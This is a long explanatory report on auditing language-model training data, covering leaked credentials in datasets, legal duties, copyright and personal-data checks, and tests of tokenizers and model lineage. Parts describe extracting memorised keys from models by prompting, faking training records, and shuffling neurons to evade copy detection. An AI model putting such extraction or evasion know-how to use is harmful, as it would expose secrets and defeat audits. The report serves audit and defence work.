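GitGuardian's total is so much larger partly because it includes keys that no longer work or that nobody can test. Adding the two figures would count some keys twice, because the GitHub repositories come from The Stack v3, a collection of code for training models, and Ayrey's datasets also include versions of The Stack.

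Leon used TruffleHog to scan 400 terabytes, in about 90,000 files, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Leon counted only keys that their issuers accepted. These keys appeared on 2.76 million pages. Of the keys, 63% were on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times. DeepSeek is in the title because it trains on Common Crawl, but Leon had no access to the company's own training set, and developers usually filter such an archive before using it. The scan shows that the unfiltered archive contains live keys, but how many reached any particular model is unknown.

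Keys spread because people build new datasets from old ones. Ayrey found 44% of the live keys in more than one dataset. Someone had pasted one of them into a ChatGPT conversation that became part of a public collection of chat logs, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets. The keys also included 237 Hugging Face tokens with permission to change files, which a thief could use to tamper with models or datasets.

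Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on every public upload and emails the author if it finds a working secret. Gu and colleagues still found 2,934 tokens in the source code of applications on the site, which they blame on gaps in detection. Ayrey puts more weight on owners ignoring the emails. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case a hosting site's scan doesn't replace the auditor's own.

The true numbers are probably higher, because Truffle Security had only the latest version of each GitHub repository and none of these scans covers private code. GitGuardian found a secret in 32.2% of the internal company repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It suggests that developers are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see.

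### Secrets that a model has memorised

A model may memorise a key from its training data, but the key becomes readable only when the model writes it out, so searching the weight file for its characters will not reveal it. For each token of the key, training slightly adjusts a vast number of weights so that the model gives that token a higher score when it follows the preceding text. The same weights also help to predict everything else the model writes, and no group of them spells out the key. When the model runs on similar text, its layers together produce a high score for the key's first token, then for the second once the first is in place, and so on.

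A text search of the file can still find a secret that someone has written as ordinary text in the header or metadata, but it does not reveal what the model has learned.

Finding memorised keys therefore requires a dynamic test. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on code containing real keys they had created for the purpose, 100 from each of five services. They gave the models similar code to complete. With plain prompting, the three models reproduced on average 28, 30 and 44 of the 100 keys per service. They reproduced 51 to 59 of the Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. A more elaborate method raised the three averages to 35, 35 and 49.

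These rates come from small training sets in which every example contained a key, so they don't predict how often a large model would reveal a key that appeared among trillions of training tokens. The same team tested three deployed models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It published six keys from their answers, with the middles masked, and found each full key in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, it did not check whether the keys worked. The matches are good evidence of memorisation, but some of the strings could be expired keys or samples from documentation.

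Models also invent strings that look like keys. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) separates real keys from invented ones using the model's probability for each token, which again requires running the model. In the fine-tuning tests by Zhao and colleagues, only about 24% of the plausible Google keys and 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real, even after filtering.

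An auditor with access to the training data has a much easier task, because they can scan the data for real keys and check whether any appear in the model's answers. Finding none is reassuring but not conclusive, since a different prompt might have produced one.

### Scan before training, then revoke

The best time to scan is before training, when removing a key from the data still keeps it out of the model. Removing duplicate documents also helps, because models reproduce repeated text far more often than text that appears only once in the training data. Models are therefore most likely to reproduce widely copied keys, like the one in 1,131 datasets.

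If the key has already been public, its owner should revoke it by telling the issuer to stop accepting it. Deleting the file is not enough, because the key remains in the repository's history, in other people's copies and possibly in models trained on any of them. Once revoked, the key is useless to anyone who extracts it from a model. Retraining on clean data would also remove the key from the model, but it costs far more than revocation and leaves the other copies in place.

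Many owners never revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes a similar test in August 2026 of 10,616 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud service, 88% of which still worked.

Outside auditors usually can't revoke a key and have to find someone who can. Almost half of Wiz's reports to companies never arrived or got no answer. Leon had too many key owners to contact and instead went to the issuers with the most affected customers. Together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Personal data in a training set has no equivalent remedy and needs separate checks.

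## How is training data checked for legal compliance?

A training set can be unlawful because it contains personal data that the developer had no right to use, books copied from a pirate site, or images that are illegal to possess. An auditor can search for all of these if they have the data, but otherwise depends on the developer's records. Several laws now specify what developers must publish.

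### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those who release weights openly, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the summary has been compulsory for new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

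The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for the summary. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe private data in general terms, and disclose whether they trained on users' data or on text generated by other models. For scraped websites, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and small companies may list fewer.

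Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission checks whether the provider has met the two duties but does not assess individual works in the training data. The courts decide whether a developer could lawfully use a particular book.

The main copyright rule is Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive, which allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Whether this covers training language models is disputed. The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering the question for the first time in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November 2026. According to the summary by Cornelißen (2026)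 in *EuGH-Gutachten*, his provisional view is that Article 4 usually covers training, but developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion does not bind the court, but it often follows such advice.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interest". They must show that the interest is lawful, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained how this test applies to AI models (EDPB (2024)).

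California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before each release or substantial modification. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level" summary of the datasets, covering, among other things, their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, the law does not define this summary and has no compliance mechanism. An act amending the section, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, keeps the 1 January 2026 deadline.

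Under the draft of China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, published as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, developers assess a source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, lists the same threshold for the final version. Developers should also keep personal information and copyrighted works out of the data unless they have permission, according to CSET's translation of the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts.

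A companion standard, *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025), covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. CSET notes that its draft counted criticism of Communist Party rule as unsafe content, so a Chinese audit checks a dataset's political content as well as its legal compliance.

| Law or standard | Main duty on training data | In effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public summary and copyright policy | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
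| GDPR | Legal basis for using personal data | 25 May 2018 | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| California Civil Code, section 3111 | Public documentation | 1 January 2026 | None in the section |
| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Checks on sources and content | 1 November 2025 | None, because the standard is only recommended |

Other Chinese laws do carry penalties. Fines for serious breaches of the personal information law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

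### Sources, licences and opt-outs

The auditor starts with a list of every dataset, including where it came from, when the developer obtained it, its version and its licence. The auditor then has to trace each dataset back to the original source, because whoever assembled it may have had no right to license its contents.

The licence shown on a hosting site is too unreliable to replace these checks. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and over 50% of the licence entries were wrong.

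How a developer obtained a work can matter as much as what the work is. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. An auditor should therefore look for download logs, purchase records and file names typical of pirate libraries.

For scraped pages, the auditor also checks opt-outs. Most sites express them in robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of the site named crawlers should avoid. The auditor takes each page's address and crawl date, finds an archived copy of the site's robots.txt from that date, and tests whether it barred the crawler. The date matters because many sites have changed their rules. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that robots.txt now fully blocked AI crawlers from about 5%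 of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages from 2019, and from 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

The figure is 5% or 45% depending on which kind of opt-out counts. A program can read robots.txt, but terms of service are written for people. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that opt-outs work only if they follow a standard machine-readable form. A standard form would make audits easier, but it would also shift work onto rights holders. Robots.txt also applies only to the site that hosts it, so if someone copies an article to another site, the original publisher's file does not cover the copy.

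### Searching for illegal material

Auditors check for material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child abuse, by comparing hashes of the files with lists held by child-protection organisations, so they never have to look at the images. A cryptographic hash finds only identical files, so the lists also include perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image.

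Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked LAION-5B, a collection of links to nearly six billion images with captions. He found 3,226 entries that pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material, and other organisations confirmed many of them. The true number was probably higher because some links had stopped working, he checked only images that a classifier had marked as likely to be unsafe, and hash lists contain only known images.

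A random sample would almost certainly have missed these entries. TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024 that preceded the national standard, tells developers to inspect at least 4,000 random items by hand and requires 96% of them to pass. A sample of that size estimates the overall share of bad items to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is good enough for a 5% threshold. But if one document in 100,000 is illegal, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one is

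1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

Sampling is therefore suitable for judging a source as a whole, while a search for rare material has to cover every file.

### Finding copies of protected works

Copies of a text are rarely identical, so auditors compare short runs of words instead of whole files. Suppose that a protected poem contains the first of these lines and a training document contains the second:

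- the lamp burned low above the quiet garden wall
- a lamp burned low above the quiet garden all night

The first line has seven runs of three consecutive words, and the second has eight. They share five, from "lamp burned low" to "the quiet garden", so together they have 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 different runs. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs, which here is 5/10 = 0.5. Containment is the share of the protected line's runs that also occur in the document, which here is 5/7, or 71%.

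An auditor looking for particular works needs containment, because Jaccard similarity falls when the matching text is part of a much longer page. If the second line sits in a web page of 1,000 words with no other overlap and no repeated runs, the page has 998 runs. The Jaccard similarity falls to 5/1,000, or 0.5%, but the containment is still 71%. Tools that remove duplicate pages normally use Jaccard similarity, so they will miss a song lyric quoted inside a long article.

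Comparing every pair of documents in a large dataset would take far too long. A common shortcut, MinHash, reduces each document to a short list of numbers. To get one number, a program applies a hash function to every run of words and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents get the same number equals their Jaccard similarity, J. Penedo and colleagues, who built the web collection described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), computed 112 numbers per document in 14 groups of eight. They treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The chance of that is

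1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴,

which is 92% for a similarity of 0.8, 77% for 0.75 and only 5% for 0.5. The settings suit the removal of near-identical pages, but they would miss most pairs as similar as the two lines above.

Measures based on shared words miss translations and thorough paraphrases. A match may also be a lawful quotation, a work out of copyright or a text the developer has licensed, so the auditor has to check each match against the licence records. The auditor also needs copies of the protected works to search for, and no complete list of those works exists.

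### Detecting personal data

Pattern matching finds most email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers because they have regular formats. Finding names and other descriptions of people requires a trained model that labels words in context.

In 2023, the developers of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, tested a detector for personal data in their training data. Its F1 score was above 90% for names, email addresses and IP addresses, but only about 59% for usernames. F1 combines the share of real items that a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct. These figures are for computer code, and personal data may be harder to detect in ordinary prose. Even a detector that misses only 2% of ten million email addresses leaves 200,000 in the dataset.

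A text can still identify someone after names, numbers and addresses are removed. "The mayor's younger daughter, who broke her leg in the 2019 flood" contains none of these, but her neighbours would know who she is. Using personal data may be lawful under the GDPR, so an auditor who finds it also has to look for the developer's written assessment of the legal basis for using it, and for a way for people to object.

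### Is the declared data the data used?

All of these checks examine the dataset that the developer hands over, but a developer could hand over a clean dataset and train on a different one. Outsiders have great difficulty showing this, as the Hungarian case illustrates. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that the Advocate General considered the questions about training inadmissible partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

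A hash commitment is the partial solution that requires the least computation. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left, called the root. Publishing the root commits the developer to the whole dataset, since changing any document would change the root. The developer can later prove that a document was in the dataset by revealing only the hashes on the path from that document to the root. For a billion documents, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

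The commitment proves that the dataset existed in that form on that date. It doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, or on nothing else. For that, the developer has to record the training and let someone repeat parts of it. Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to the question of which data a model saw. In outline:

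1. The developer commits to the data, its order, the training code and the random seed that sets the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
3. The auditor picks some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training on the committed data.
4. If the result matches the next checkpoint, the record for that interval is probably genuine.
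5. The hash of the last checkpoint has to match the released model.

Checking hashes is static, but replay is not, because the checkpoints process training data.

Replay also takes a lot of computation and storage. If a developer recorded 1,000 intervals and used undeclared data in ten of them, an auditor who replayed 50 random intervals would use about 5% of the original training computation and have a 40% chance of hitting at least one of the ten. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 12 bytes per weight in a common set-up, so 1,000 checkpoints of a model with eight billion weights would fill 96 terabytes.

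Choi and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation because it runs the checkpoint without retraining it. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that the training record lists for the preceding interval, the record is suspect. In their experiments, their methods together caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning.

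Exact replay is difficult because different graphics processors round numbers differently, and the small errors grow. Auditors therefore have to accept results that are close but not identical. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used that tolerance to construct false training records with less computation than real training takes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for tolerance by recording how numbers were rounded. Its method reproduced training exactly on three types of processor, but the largest model tested was GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Cryptographic proofs could let auditors verify training without replaying it or seeing the data, but they are even further from practical use. A 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with ten million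 weights.

Even a perfect record would show only that the developer used the declared text, not where the content of that text came from. The committed dataset may contain text generated by another model, and that model may have learned from pirated books.

Apertus, the Swiss project with open training data, comes closest to allowing this kind of verification by outsiders. For most models, nobody outside the company could attempt it. (Methods that infer training data from a finished model need less cooperation, but they give weaker evidence.)

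### How complete are the published records?

A summary can satisfy the AI Act and still leave out most sources. The Commission describes its template as a "common minimal baseline". Under the template's rule on domains, a developer who scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them. The owner of a small website would probably not find it on the list, but the developer could still have scraped it.

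*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on what they voluntarily disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The index measures whether companies disclose information, so a high score does not show that the information is true.

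An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its base model, datasets and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for this information. Tools that generate these documents usually copy the model's page, including its omissions and errors, and the licence figures from Longpre and colleagues suggest there are many. An auditor should therefore treat the entries as claims to check. An empty dataset field means the source is unknown, so a tool that reports it as "no issues found" is misleading.

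### Do the weights contain the works?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, anyone who stores or distributes the weights may need the rights holder's permission. Courts in Munich and London ruled differently on whether weights contain such copies, within eight days of each other in November 2025.

The London ruling, on 4 November, concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not allege that the model stored its pictures. The judge accepted that a model could count as an "article"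 under the relevant law, but not as an infringing copy. She found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are only the product of learned patterns, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

She then gave Getty permission to appeal. In the transcript, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she said that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the point before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

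The Munich ruling, on 11 November, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI and showed that simple prompts made its models reproduce the lyrics exactly or almost exactly. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court also held that the exception for text and data mining covers creating a dataset but not training a model. This reading of the exception conflicts with the Advocate General's provisional view. OpenAI has appealed.

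The same Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case between GEMA and the music generator Suno over six songs. The court held that a model need not contain an exact copy of a work if its weights retain part of the work's content. Conventus Law reports that the court relied on research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. This ruling is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de.

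The German and UK rulings conflict less than they seem to. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* says the courts had very different evidence and defined reproduction differently. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that the model stored its pictures. Both findings of fact could be correct, since a model may memorise a few heavily repeated works and nothing recognisable of the rest.

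Legal scholars also disagree about whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that most German and international writers think it does, while a minority object that nobody can identify a specific work within the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which criticises the Munich ruling, similarly argues that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it. This is true, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because courts treat compressed audio files as copies even though nobody can read a song in those without software either. The better objection is that an audio file reliably yields one particular song, while a model yields a given lyric only sometimes and only for some works.

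In Germany, the Munich rulings make memorisation a legal risk for anyone who stores the weights, including companies that only downloaded them. A static audit of the weights cannot measure that risk, since GEMA's evidence came from running the model. An auditor with the training data can at least count how often each protected work appears and pass the most repeated ones on for dynamic testing. In England, under the High Court's ruling, possessing the weights is not in itself an infringement, so an auditor there should concentrate on where the training took place and how the developer obtained the works. A company that operates in both countries has to plan for the stricter German rule, at least until the appeals are decided.

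There is a similar dispute over whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights hold only fragments and statistical relations. The EDPB rejected such a general answer five months later. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. National authorities have to decide this case by case.

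If a developer used personal data unlawfully and the model retains it, another company that deploys the model should carry out its own assessment, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if the model is truly anonymous, the developer's earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful. Authorities can still fine the developer, restrict processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. Because the weights alone cannot confirm that a model is anonymous, a company relying on that claim should ask the developer for the extraction tests that support it.

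## What do the weights and tokenizer reveal about the training data?

An auditor without access to a model's training data usually has to rely on the developer's description of it, but the model's files also contain some evidence. The tokenizer reflects the text used to build it, and the weights can show which tokens hardly appeared in training and which older model the model was derived from.

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

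Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, which in English are single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer's files list these merges in order because the software has to apply them in the same order to new text.

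The tokenizer's merge list records which pair of tokens was most common at each step of its training. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is frequent in code and rare in prose. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the whole list to estimate the proportions of each language, code and other kinds of text in the tokenizer's training data.

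Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and code in unknown shares. The auditor takes samples of each, equal in size, and counts three pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Count in English | Count in code |
|---|---|---|
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 40 |
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| s + e | 15 | 20 |

Let x be the share of English. If the first merge in the list is the semicolon and line break, that pair must have been at least as frequent in the mixture as t + h:

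40(1 − x) ≥ 30x + 10(1 − x), so x ≤ 0.5.

If the second merge is t + h, that pair must have been at least as frequent as s + e:

30x + 10(1 − x) ≥ 15x + 20(1 − x), so x ≥ 0.4.

After two merges, the auditor knows that English made up between 40% and 50% of the text.

A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives one inequality for every competing pair. Some of the inequalities contradict each other because the auditor's samples are not the original text. The method therefore allows each inequality to be violated by some amount and looks for the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a linear programme, a standard problem with efficient solvers, although solving it for a commercial tokenizer can still take up to a day.

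Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. With five sources of mostly English text, such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because these sources share most of their vocabulary. In both tests, the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' text. When the team used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages, the error rose to about 1.7 points. An auditor's error will probably be closer to 1.7 points, or higher.

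Companies often publish the tokenizer of a closed model so that customers can estimate their costs, so the method also works for some models whose weights are secret. Hayase and colleagues give these estimates, among others:

| Tokenizer | Estimated content of its training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English, including 15% books |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code |
| GPT-4o | 39% languages other than English |
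| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 17% books |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% languages other than English |
| Llama | 23% books |

These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that developers typically train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset. Llama's two datasets seem to differ a lot, since Meta reported that books made up only 4.5% of the model's training data. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's choice of text, and only the last 27,744 reflect Meta's. An auditor should therefore compare the list with those of older tokenizers before estimating anything from it.

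### Tokens the model hardly saw

If the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text, the vocabulary will contain tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. The embedding table, which holds a vector for each token, can reveal them. Each vector starts as small random numbers. In a common set-up, training on a text adjusts only the input vectors of the tokens in that text, but weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so the vector of an unused token keeps getting shorter.

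Two static checks are to list the shortest token vectors and to look for vectors that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025), which presents a method for building multilingual tokenizers, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, averaged their vectors, and searched for the real tokens closest to that average. Nobody can add dummy tokens to a finished model, but many vocabularies have reserved tokens that can serve the same purpose.

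An under-trained token can also be evidence of how the developer cleaned the data. BPE creates a token only if its characters often occurred together in the tokenizer's training text. If the token was rare in the model's training text, the developer probably filtered out that kind of text before training the model or used a different source.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as GPT-4o and GPT-5. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, found about 936 tokens whose vectors had a length of around 2, while the longest vectors had a length of almost 250. These 936 were reserved tokens and certain single bytes, and they probably never occurred in training.

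Among tokens with characters outside the basic Latin set, many of the longest vectors belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. These phrases must have been common in the tokenizer's training text, but the vector lengths did not show whether the model had learned from them. The author had expected rare tokens to have short vectors and could not firmly explain why these were long.

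The author then ran a dynamic test, asking several OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 translated 18 of them correctly every time and never translated 19 of them correctly. A model receives a token as a single unit rather than as separate characters, so it is unlikely to translate a token correctly unless it was trained on text containing it. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained those phrases.

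The source of the phrases is less clear. The models did better on phrases with more GitHub search hits (correlation 0.45), and GitHub hosts lists of spam phrases for moderators to block. GPT-5 could have learned the phrases from such lists without being trained on any pages from pornographic sites.

### Does one model descend from another?

A fine-tuned model inherits whatever its base model learned, so an auditor who identifies the base model also learns something about the training data. Developers often don't name the base model. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing models, over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

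Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so comparing two models weight by weight can show whether one was derived from the other, unless someone has reordered the neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward network has one set of weights for reading the running vector and another for writing to it. Swapping two neurons along with their weights changes the positions of the numbers in the file but not the function the model computes. Someone who has copied a model can shuffle thousands of neurons per layer with a short program.

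*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for comparing two models. It uses the fact that a model's neurons can be reordered without changing its output. The null hypothesis is that the two models started training from separate random weights. If so, every order of neurons is equally likely, because the starting weights are random and the usual training methods treat all neurons alike. The auditor shuffles one model's neurons 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that two unrelated models would produce such a result 1% of the time.

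A faster version finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two models' neurons in each layer and checks whether each neuron is paired with the one in the same position. It then combines the results from all layers into one p-value.

The team applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the faster version gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since it split from Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

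Two models trained on the same data from different starting weights count as unrelated here. The team trained two such models, and the test found no significant evidence in their weights that they were related (p-values between 0.64 and 0.82). A model trained on another model's answers also counts as unrelated, although it may have learned a great deal from them.

The fast test needs only the weights, but a copier can defeat it by shuffling the neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that runs both models on the same text. In these models each neuron multiplies two signals. The test matches neurons between the models by the first signal, matches them again by the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models they should agree even if the neurons have been shuffled. The test recognised every related pair of models, and it still worked when the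 team replaced a layer's feed-forward network with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. But the test is dynamic, since it has to run the models, and its output has been shown to behave like a p-value only in experiments, not by proof.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, deal with reordering without running either model. Their method, MDIR, begins with the embedding tables:

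1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain, so that the models may have different tokenizers.
2. Find the rotation that brings one model's vectors for these tokens closest to the other's.
3. Find the reordering of coordinates that is most similar to this rotation, and measure the agreement, t. It is at most d, the number of coordinates.
4. Compute p = d! × exp(−t²/2).

For unrelated models and one fixed order, t is close to a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The factor d! accounts for step 3 searching through every possible order. With 4,096 coordinates, t must exceed about 245 before the formula gives a value below 1. A perfect match has t = 4,096, which makes p extremely small. If the embeddings match, the method goes on to the other matrices.

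MDIR had an AUC of 1.000 on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein warn that some combinations of changes could evade it. They also say that embeddings alone are normally enough to detect copying when nobody has tried to hide it, which suggests that deliberately hidden copying is harder to detect.

### Two accusations of copying

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's four types of attention matrix, giving four curves per model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among twelve models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also showed that several models with a known parent had nearly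 the same curves as that parent.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reports.

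The correlation deserves an explanation, but it isn't proof. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached 0.9, and twelve models are a small sample for judging how rare such a value is. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that summary statistics this coarse often fail to tell models apart. However, HonestAGI's method achieved an AUC of 0.995 in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark. The weights of both models are public, so anyone can apply a test that yields a p-value, and the result would be stronger evidence than either side's statement.

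The second case shows how a similarity score can mislead. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Upstage was competing in a government programme for independently built Korean models. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. These weights scale each coordinate. They start at 1 and mostly stay positive.

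Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion. At a briefing the next day, he presented training logs and checkpoints, according to Digital Today. He also said that Solar shared only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model, whereas tokenizers of one family usually share more than 70%.

Kim was right about the statistic. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers of similar size always do, more or less. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the ordinary correlation, which here is −1. Sionic AI repeated its analysis in this way and published the results in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*:

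| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, its known fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

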